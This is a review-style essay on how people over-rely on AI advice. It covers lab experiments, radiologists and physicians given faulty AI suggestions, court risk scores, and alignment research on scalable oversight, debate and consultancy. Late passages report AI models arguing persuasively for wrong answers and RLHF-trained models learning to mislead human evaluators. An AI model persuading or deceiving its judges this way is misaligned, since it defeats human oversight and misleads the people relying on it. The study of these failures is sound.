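Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't read it. An explanation should help when it is easy to check and the task is hard.

To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

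In the hardest mazes, with 85 people per group, overreliance was clearly lower when the route was drawn. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds. If people accepted half of the wrong answers when the route wasn't drawn, a reduction of that size would lower the rate to about 15% (range 6% to 29%). A later study with 114 new participants found a reduction at least as large.

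The paper's claim that explanations help *only* in hard tasks has weaker support. In easy mazes, the estimated reduction was 0.16, with an interval from −1.68 to 2.17, which includes the estimate for hard mazes. In medium mazes, the reduction was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08). The difference between hard and easy mazes is about 1.6 (roughly −0.6 to 3.7). The paper takes the easy-maze result as confirming that explanations make no difference there, but the data are too imprecise to show that.

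There is better evidence that the *form* of an explanation matters. People overrelied more when the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the route, by 1.63 in both medium and hard mazes (intervals 0.56 to 2.78 and 0.69 to 2.57). The researchers recruited the written-route group later than the participants they compared it with, so differences between the two batches may have contributed. In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But that group had only 15 people, so the true share who would sometimes accept one could be as high as a fifth.

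### Why the results disagree

Low power cannot explain why explanations hurt in one set of experiments and helped in the other, because both effects are clearly different from zero. The difference most likely comes from what the explanations showed. A line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, while a price formula shows how the model reached its answer but still leaves the reader to notice that the formula makes no sense for this apartment. This is an inference, because the tasks also differ in other ways and nobody has tested both kinds of explanation on the same task.

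Pooled estimates are of little help here. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between systems with and without explanations. They pooled overall performance rather than acceptance of wrong answers, and an average over explanations like these would combine benefits with harms.

Independent teams using different tasks have found that explanations failed to help people catch errors, as in the used-car experiment. The reduction in overreliance comes from one team, which used mazes and a simulated AI.

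For language models, the closest test is a comparison within Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues. People accepted the wrong answer 17% of the time when they saw only the hint and 42% when the AI could argue for it in conversation, a difference of 25 points (17 to 33). The model was trying to persuade, so an honest explanation might do less harm. But a fluent argument for a wrong answer has no easily visible error, and readers who can't check it may find it convincing.

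### Making people think first

Another approach leaves the explanation alone and changes when or how people see it. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*, meaning steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them:

- People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer.
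- They saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The researchers analysed data from 199 online workers, who chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. Each person used two designs. The main analysis compared the three forcing designs with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

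When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The interval for this 16-point difference, calculated from the test statistics, is about 6 to 26 points (d = 0.36). On the full decision, which also included the replacement, acceptance fell only from 30% to 26%, with an interval from about −4 to 12 points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

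The forcing designs did not fully protect people from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. People without AI help got 49% of the same questions right.

Overall accuracy did not improve either. People chose the right ingredient in 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with forcing. Judging from the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, but a drop that size could be due to chance.

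If the drop is real, whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the experiment's 25% error rate, the gains and losses roughly cancel. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would add about 1 point from caught errors and lose nearly 5 points on cases where the AI was right. Forcing could still be worthwhile if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the extra human errors.

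### What forcing costs

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the ordinary ones. They did not find the task more difficult, and they liked the forcing designs only slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance. The 30-second delay would also add up to a lot of time for anyone who makes hundreds of decisions a day.

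Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full decision, these people's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. Only the first gain was significant, but the difference between the gains was about 6 points, with an interval from roughly −2 to 14, which includes zero. When choosing the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that forcing would widen the gap between the two kinds of user.

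### Later tests of forcing

Chen and colleagues later tested related designs in their diabetes experiment. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support. Accuracy improved significantly when participants were shown the AI's confidence next to their own (p = .004), but not when they were asked questions to make them reflect on the suggestion (p = .30) or were asked to enter their own confidence (p = .67).

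With only 18 people in each group, these results provide little evidence about which design is best. A comparison of any two groups had about a 30% chance of detecting a medium effect. The researchers instead tested each group separately for improvement, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two designs differ. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 2021 result.

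The apartment experiments indirectly support the idea that people who have already looked at a problem are more likely to notice something odd. In Experiment 3, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to price every apartment before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its errors better than people in the first two experiments had. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups.

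Answering first does not by itself prevent people from accepting wrong AI advice. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and Chen and colleagues answered alone before hearing from the AI, and many still gave up correct answers. Because everyone answered first, neither experiment can show whether doing so reduced the number of errors people accepted. A direct test with a current language model would randomly assign some people to answer first and others to see the AI's argument immediately.

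Motivation may matter as much as the order of steps. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid each participant 1 cent for some correct answers and 50 cents for others. Overreliance was 0.93 lower in log-odds with the larger bonus (0.41 to 1.46). If people accepted half of the wrong answers for 1 cent, they would accept about 28% for 50 cents. Most online experiments pay little or nothing for accuracy, so they may overstate how often people accept wrong advice when they have something to lose.

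## Studies of doctors, judges and other professionals

Professional training gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. In small experiments, mistaken suggestions lead doctors, much like lay people, to get many cases wrong that they would otherwise get right, though very experienced doctors seem to make fewer of these errors. In a far larger experiment, AI advice did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and their experience did not predict who would benefit. Seeing a risk score changed few bail decisions in a Wisconsin court. Researchers have rarely followed professionals long enough to learn whether their vigilance or skill declines.

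### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a press release by the journal's publisher, RSNA, titled *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

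| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But the estimate compares readings with right and wrong AI suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI. Some radiologists would have misread some of those 12 mammograms without AI, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong advice.

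*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing baseline of readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely marked harmless features as aneurysms. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The pattern matches the mammogram results, but 30 readings per experience level imply only three readers at each.

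### What a few readers can show

Both experiments have the usual design for research on professionals, in which a few people each judge many cases, because experts' time is expensive and old scans cost little to reuse. Researchers who use this design tend to count readings instead of people. The aneurysm team compared its 360 readings with the minimum from its power analysis, and *The virtual reference radiologist*, another test of AI help, did the same with 240. Readings by one person resemble one another, so these totals overstate how much the studies can show about radiologists in general.

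The mammogram experiment gives a good estimate of the average result for its own readers. The 27 readers averaged 81% accuracy with right suggestions and 27% with wrong ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy with wrong suggestions might have been somewhat different if the experiment had used another set of 12.

The study's estimate of the difference by experience is much less precise. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists scored 26 points higher than the inexperienced ones, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 13 to 39 points. The difference is probably real, but the five veterans may just have been better at reading those mammograms, so it does not show that experience makes people resist bad advice.

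The experiment says least about a radiologist who was not in it. The five very experienced readers had a standard deviation of 9.1 points. For a sixth reader of the same kind, the 95% prediction interval is

45.5 ± 2.78 × 9.1 × √(1 + 1/5),

or 18% to 73%. A hospital could not tell from this whether its own senior radiologist would catch most of the AI's errors or few of them.

The participants' individual scores are also unreliable. Each reader saw 12 wrong suggestions, so luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 14 percentage points among equally good readers, which is more than the five veterans showed. Measuring one person's rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 wrong suggestions, or 2,000 cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

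Some conclusions about experience come from even fewer people. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, AI help significantly improved the accuracy of a radiologist with 26 years of experience but not that of a colleague with 15 years. The paper suggests a ceiling effect, since the second radiologist had done better without AI. With only one person at each level of experience, any difference between the two can look like an effect of experience or skill.

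### No average gain for 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. They used three designs to cover one another's weaknesses:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, with a different set of patients in each condition.
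- 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers.
- 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average judgement of five specialists. They also accounted for similarities among readings by the same radiologist and among readings of the same patient.

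The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. AI advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Someone who combines information correctly should not get worse, on average, from having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula:

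log-odds of the final judgement = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading.

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts the AI's evidence only if their own reading did not already include it. The radiologists had d close to 1 but a smaller b, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

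Suppose half of similar patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 70%, and the AI, using the same shadow, also reports 70%. The AI's report adds no information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 70%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, and arrives at 84%. Giving the report half weight still leads to 78%. A radiologist can therefore underweight the AI in general and still adjust too much in response to it in a particular case.

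Guo and colleagues found that lay people's main loss also came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. That conclusion depends on this AI, this task and accepting five specialists' opinion as the standard, though the results held under several other versions of that standard.

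### Predicting who benefits

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so its results are not independent evidence. The study measured each radiologist's error on a scale from 0 to 100 and defined the benefit of AI as the reduction in that error.

After adjusting for noise, Yu and colleagues found that the half of the radiologists who benefited most gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36. The tiny p-value for this split means little, because sorting people by a result guarantees a difference in that result. The 0.83-point gap is small compared with the differences in skill, since average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The gap was larger for some individual judgements, such as whether an X-ray was abnormal at all.

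Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Yu and colleagues used all three to sort radiologists into those likely to gain less and those likely to gain more, and the two groups gained 0.09 and 0.07 points respectively. The published intervals are consistent with a difference of about 0.4 points in either direction, roughly half the gap between the most and least helped radiologists, so a moderate link with experience is possible.

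When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their benefit from AI on another, they found no significant relationship between the two. Using the same patients for both measurements gives a clear relationship in which weaker radiologists seem to benefit more, as many people expect, but chance can produce this pattern. Suppose AI has no effect and a radiologist's true error is 10 points with or without it. If bad luck raises the measured error without AI to 12, the later measurement with AI will probably be near 10, which looks like a gain of 2. If good luck lowers the first measurement, AI will probably appear to make the radiologist worse.

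The AI's accuracy mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but rose by 17 points (interval 9 to 24) when the AI was off by more than 80. The AI rarely made such extreme mistakes, and radiologists moved only part of the way towards its estimate when it did, but they did not reliably recognise the mistakes.

These results and those of the mammogram experiment can both be true because the two studies measured different things. An experienced radiologist may resist more of an AI's errors but also gain less from its correct answers, which leaves the overall benefit unchanged.

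### Faulty advice from ChatGPT

Language models give doctors arguments as well as scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the physicians.

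Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice on six cases scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those offered faulty advice on three of the six scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the drop on the three faulty ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been nearer 40 points.

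The interval is about as narrow as it would be if 264 physicians had each diagnosed one case. If each physician's six scores correlate at 0.2, the interval widens to roughly 6 to 22 points, which still excludes zero. The trial therefore gives good evidence that faulty advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, even after training. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice or whether the training helped.

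*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language makes errors more convincing than a score alone, and notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. A test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without a written argument. In online experiments by Jones and colleagues, a similar change more than doubled acceptance of wrong answers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation with trainee radiologists, counted every answer that matched a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

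AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy with a systematically biased AI. Clinicians scored 61.7% with the AI's predictions alone and 63.9% when it also explained them.

### Doctors compared with lay people

The best available comparison is the share of right answers that people lose when the advice is wrong. The lay figure in the table comes from the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the doctors' figures come from the published averages. Where a study had no condition without AI, the baseline is accuracy with right advice, which probably overstates the loss.

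| People | Task | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 108 lay people | Meal planning | 46% |
| 3 inexperienced readers | Brain scans | 63% |
| 3 moderately experienced readers | Brain scans | 22% |
| 3 very experienced readers | Brain scans | 0% |
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms | up to about 75% |
| 11 moderately experienced radiologists | Mammograms | up to about 69% |
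| 5 very experienced radiologists | Mammograms | up to about 45% |
| 44 physicians trained in AI | Written cases | up to about 40% |

The figure for the 44 physicians assumes that the whole difference in top-choice diagnoses came from the three faulty cases. The lay figure counts every right answer that someone abandoned, while the others are net changes, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Still, the table does not show that doctors in general resist wrong advice better than lay people do. The most experienced readers in each imaging study lost the least accuracy, but there were only eight of them across the studies.

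Results for lay people and professionals differ more clearly on incentives. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced lay participants' overreliance on AI. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists $120 for accuracy and found no significant difference between how AI affected them and how it affected the others. The radiologists may already have been trying hard, since their accuracy matched that of the hospital radiologists who had first read the X-rays.

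Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Logg, Minson and Moore also found that professional forecasters discounted algorithmic advice. These findings fit the low weight that radiologists gave to the AI. They need not conflict with the large losses in the table, because an expert who underuses good advice can still fail to spot bad advice.

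### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Courts provide a rarer kind of evidence, from real decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether the person can sign a promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal record to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even.

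In the first 1,891 cases, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. These rates are nearly the same, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA had a small effect on how often the judge's decisions agreed with its recommendation.

| The PSA recommended | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
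|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Either | 70% | 76% |

The PSA made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes cancelled out in the total. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's overall agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (interval about 2 to 10), which removed about a fifth of their disagreements. The PSA may have affected mostly borderline cases. In a hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the official called the decision "a close call" and followed the PSA.

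Whether the decisions got *better* is harder to measure. One kind of error is a signature bond for someone who then misses court. The other is cash bail for someone who would have returned anyway, and nobody can observe what that person would have done. Random assignment gets around the problem. The share of people who would return on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, so this unknown number cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. The difference in error rates is then the change in

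(signature bonds followed by a missed court date − signature bonds followed by attendance) / all cases.

With the published counts, this gives (221 − 484)/948 − (218 − 487)/943 = 0.008, so the error rate was 0.8 points higher with the PSA (interval about −7 to 8). The same calculation for new crimes gives −1.7 points (−9 to 6). Ben-Michael and colleagues correctly report that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but these data cannot rule out a useful improvement or a comparable harm.

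They also estimated that, for missed court dates and violent crime, always following the PSA would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made, mainly by imposing cash bail needlessly. The judge's departures from the algorithm were therefore valuable on the whole, a better result for human oversight than in most of the medical experiments.

The analyses treat the decisions as those of one judge. Each group has hundreds of cases, enough for a fair estimate of how that judge responded, but more cases from the same courtroom would not show how other judges respond.

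*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, from hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Rates of new crime and missed court dates did not change, nor did time in jail.

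One likely reason is that the PSA did not predict risk well in Dane County. The other is that cash bail changed few people's behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the PSA changed about 6% of decisions, and those were spread evenly across arrested people, it could have altered the outcome in only 0.3% of cases. No realistic trial could detect an effect that small, so we can learn little from the unchanged crime rate about how well people use algorithms.

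### Judges outside the experiment

Observational studies often report how frequently judges' decisions match a score's recommendations, but this doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges set conditions consistent with the recommendations 61% of the time, according to *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the PSA. But the Dane County judge agreed with 70% of recommendations without seeing them. The counties used different categories, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but many of the Mecklenburg decisions might have matched the recommendations even if the judges had not seen them.

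Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, had a better comparison. A large Texas county introduced risk scores all at once, so they compared cases from just before and just after the change. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. In a trial that ended after the first month, the scores would have looked like a success. The effects may have faded because judges went back to old habits, or because something else in the county changed.

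### After months of use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why early results can mislead. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the system. They separate four effects, which these invented detection rates for a radiologist illustrate:

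| Situation | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Using it after six months of use | 84% |
| Working without it after six months of use | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of 8 points. The *habituation effect*, the change that comes with repeated use, is a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, a gain of 4 points over never having the AI. The *skilling effect*, the difference between people who lose access and people who never had it, is a loss of 6 points.

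A single session measures roughly the immediate effect, which in this example is twice the lasting benefit. A longer trial can overstate the lasting benefit even more if it gives the same people AI help on some cases and not on others, as the Dane County trial did. If six months of such mixed use had the same effects as in the table, the trial would compare 84% with 74% and report a gain of 10 points, much of it due to the radiologist's loss of skill.

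Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. This design can estimate all four effects, but the results are noisier, and it needs enough professionals to fill every group, which few of the studies in this section had.

Existing trials provide little evidence about such changes. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the PSA in one case affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have lacked power. Agarwal and colleagues found that, over at most four sessions, radiologists got faster with practice but no more or less accurate. Reading times also fell over the 50 images in the mammogram experiment, possibly because readers grew more familiar with the task or checked less carefully.

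There is even less direct evidence from workplaces. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. To attribute such a loss to AI, researchers need to compare those doctors with others who worked without it over the same period, because patients, staffing and workload also change. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study that used self-reported surveys to track AI use and critical thinking over time. Doctors may not notice that they are losing a skill, so such surveys cannot replace a test of how many errors they catch.

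## Alignment researchers' experiments with human judges

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have tested whether people can judge answers they could not work out themselves. Several teams have found that people who hear two experts argue for opposite answers choose the right one roughly ten percentage points more often than people who hear only one expert. The estimates are imprecise because they come from few judges, few stories or a single AI model. Accuracy after a debate varies widely, from 88% among trained judges who saw verified quotations to about 59% among online workers who saw none.

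### Questions the judge cannot answer

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, this training rewards answers that merely sound right. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. Julian Michael, a computer scientist, described the problem to Quanta Magazine: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

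In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but online experiments by Jones and colleagues found only a limited advantage for true claims.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that whether people can judge debates between AI systems depends on uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias that can only be resolved by experiment. They also argued that this work should not wait for better AI, since they expected some problems to appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of value-laden questions in ordinary language. In the meantime, people can play the part of the AI systems.

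In most of these experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know but the participants don't, give the participants some form of help, and count how often they answer correctly. Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Participants see little or none of the text, so they have to depend on someone who has read it.

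### Short debates that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments, in which debate made no difference. The researchers hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick supporting passages from the story each question was about. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the chosen passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, which implies about 13,000 judgments for the 1,472 questions in the released data.

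On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with the passages, and 72% with both the passages and the arguments. The passages helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Each condition had thousands of judgments, so a large benefit from the arguments would probably have shown up. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

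In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments to test whether people needed to hear each side answer the other. They kept the 16 best of 32 judges, who were right 72% of the time with both rounds of arguments and 75% without any. This null result is much weaker evidence than the previous one because the published test statistics imply that only 13 judges entered the analysis, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

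### Assistants and critics

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested help through chat rather than debate. People who chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and time-limited QuALITY questions did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. This is an encouraging exception to the finding, from meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, that most combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two. Bowman and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept for the design.

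In other studies, an AI system criticises an answer and a person decides what to do about it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people noticed more flaws in answers when they saw a model's critiques. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious. People edited only 15% of the model's critiques that they used, and they rated the answers lower.

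More criticism and lower ratings could mean that people became more careful or just more negative, so it matters whether the flaws are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) studied critiques of computer code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

### Two experts against one

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result for debate. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, took turns as judges and debaters. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge saw none of the story except short, verified quotations that the debaters revealed, and could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

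The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. The researchers assigned this expert to argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

Michael and colleagues conclude that debate works better and consultancy works worse when the debaters and consultants are more skilled. The percentages do move in those directions from GPT-4 to the human experts, but debate's advantage grew by about 13 points with an interval of −4 to 29, which includes zero even when every judgment is treated as independent. Their analysis of mistakes also fits the conclusion but covers only 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

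Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts and again hid the story from the judges. They hired and trained 30 judges, then kept 21 based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In 953 judgments, accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

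The selection of judges limits how far these percentages generalize to other people. So does the quotation tool, which told judges whether a quotation came from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most AI assistants. If debate beats consultancy, that shows that an opponent helps when the adviser is often dishonest, but not that debate beats an ordinary assistant. *Confirmation bias* cites a critique of using consultancy as a benchmark for this kind of research.

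### Nineteen judges, 250 judgments

The main test by Michael and colleagues treats all 250 judgments as independent, although they came from at most 19 judges. The paper also reports a model that allows for differences between judges, which gives p = .0487. Readers can use that model's estimates to approximate a confidence interval with judges as the unit of analysis.

1. The published percentages fit 130 right answers out of 154 in debates and 71 out of 96 in consultancies. The difference is 10.5 points. If every judgment is independent, the standard error is 5.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21.
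2. Debate helps some judges more than others. The model puts the variance of this difference at 0.3 in log-odds. The standard deviation is therefore √0.3 = 0.55, or roughly 10 percentage points at these accuracy rates.
3. If all 19 people judged both debates and consultancies about equally often, this variation adds 10²/19 to the squared standard error. The new standard error is √(5.3² + 10²/19) = 5.8 points.
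4. With 19 people, a 95% interval extends 2.1 standard errors either way. It runs from about −2 to 23 points.

The best estimate is still a ten-point advantage for debate, but the data are also compatible with no advantage. An exact calculation requires the number of correct answers each judge gave in each condition. If some people judged far more often than others, the interval should be wider.

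The two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged. Without those 36, accuracy in debates would be 80% instead of 84%. This shows how much two people can change the estimated effect, though dropping the best judges after seeing the results isn't a fair way to estimate it.

Another weakness, which the confidence intervals don't account for, is that the team collected debates from February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June. Judges therefore had months of practice at debates before their first consultancy, and the group of participants changed during the study.

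### Few debaters, one set of stories, one model

Debaters, stories and AI models are samples too, just as judges are. If the benefit of debate varies across all four, the squared standard error is approximately

τ²(judges)/J + τ²(debaters)/D + τ²(stories)/S + τ²(models)/M + remaining noise,

where each τ is the standard deviation of the benefit across judges, debaters and so on, and J, D, S and M are their numbers.

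In this invented example, each standard deviation is 10 points.

| Source of variation | Number in the study | Added to the squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 20 | 5 |
| Debaters | 10 | 10 |
| Stories | 50 | 2 |
| Noise in single judgments | 250 judgments | 28 |
| Total | | 45 |

The standard error is √45 = 6.7 points. Ten times as many judgments would reduce it to 4.4 points, and most of the remaining error would come from having only ten debaters.

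Now suppose that an AI model plays all the experts and that the benefit also varies between models by 10 points. With one model, this adds 100 to the total variance, and the standard error for models in general becomes 12 points. A study of one model can't estimate this variation. Its interval describes only that model, which developers will usually have replaced by the time anyone applies the result.

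In the study by Michael and colleagues, having several judgments on the same story was probably a minor problem, because the debates covered about 54 stories and judgments on the same story varied about as much as judgments on different ones. However, all the stories came from the same collection, and Julian Michael named the single domain as a caveat in a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The statistical model also did not account for differences between debaters.

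### Convincing wrong answers

Consultancy can also show what happens when an AI system learns to please its judge. Khan and colleagues had their models write several versions of each argument and pass on the one that a second model rated most persuasive, then tested the effect on AI judges. In debates, judges chose the right answer more often when the models were more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the advocate of the right answer more than the opponent. In consultancy, accuracy fell, because consultants improved most at arguing for wrong answers.

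Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared language models before and after training on human approval, giving human evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often afterward, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

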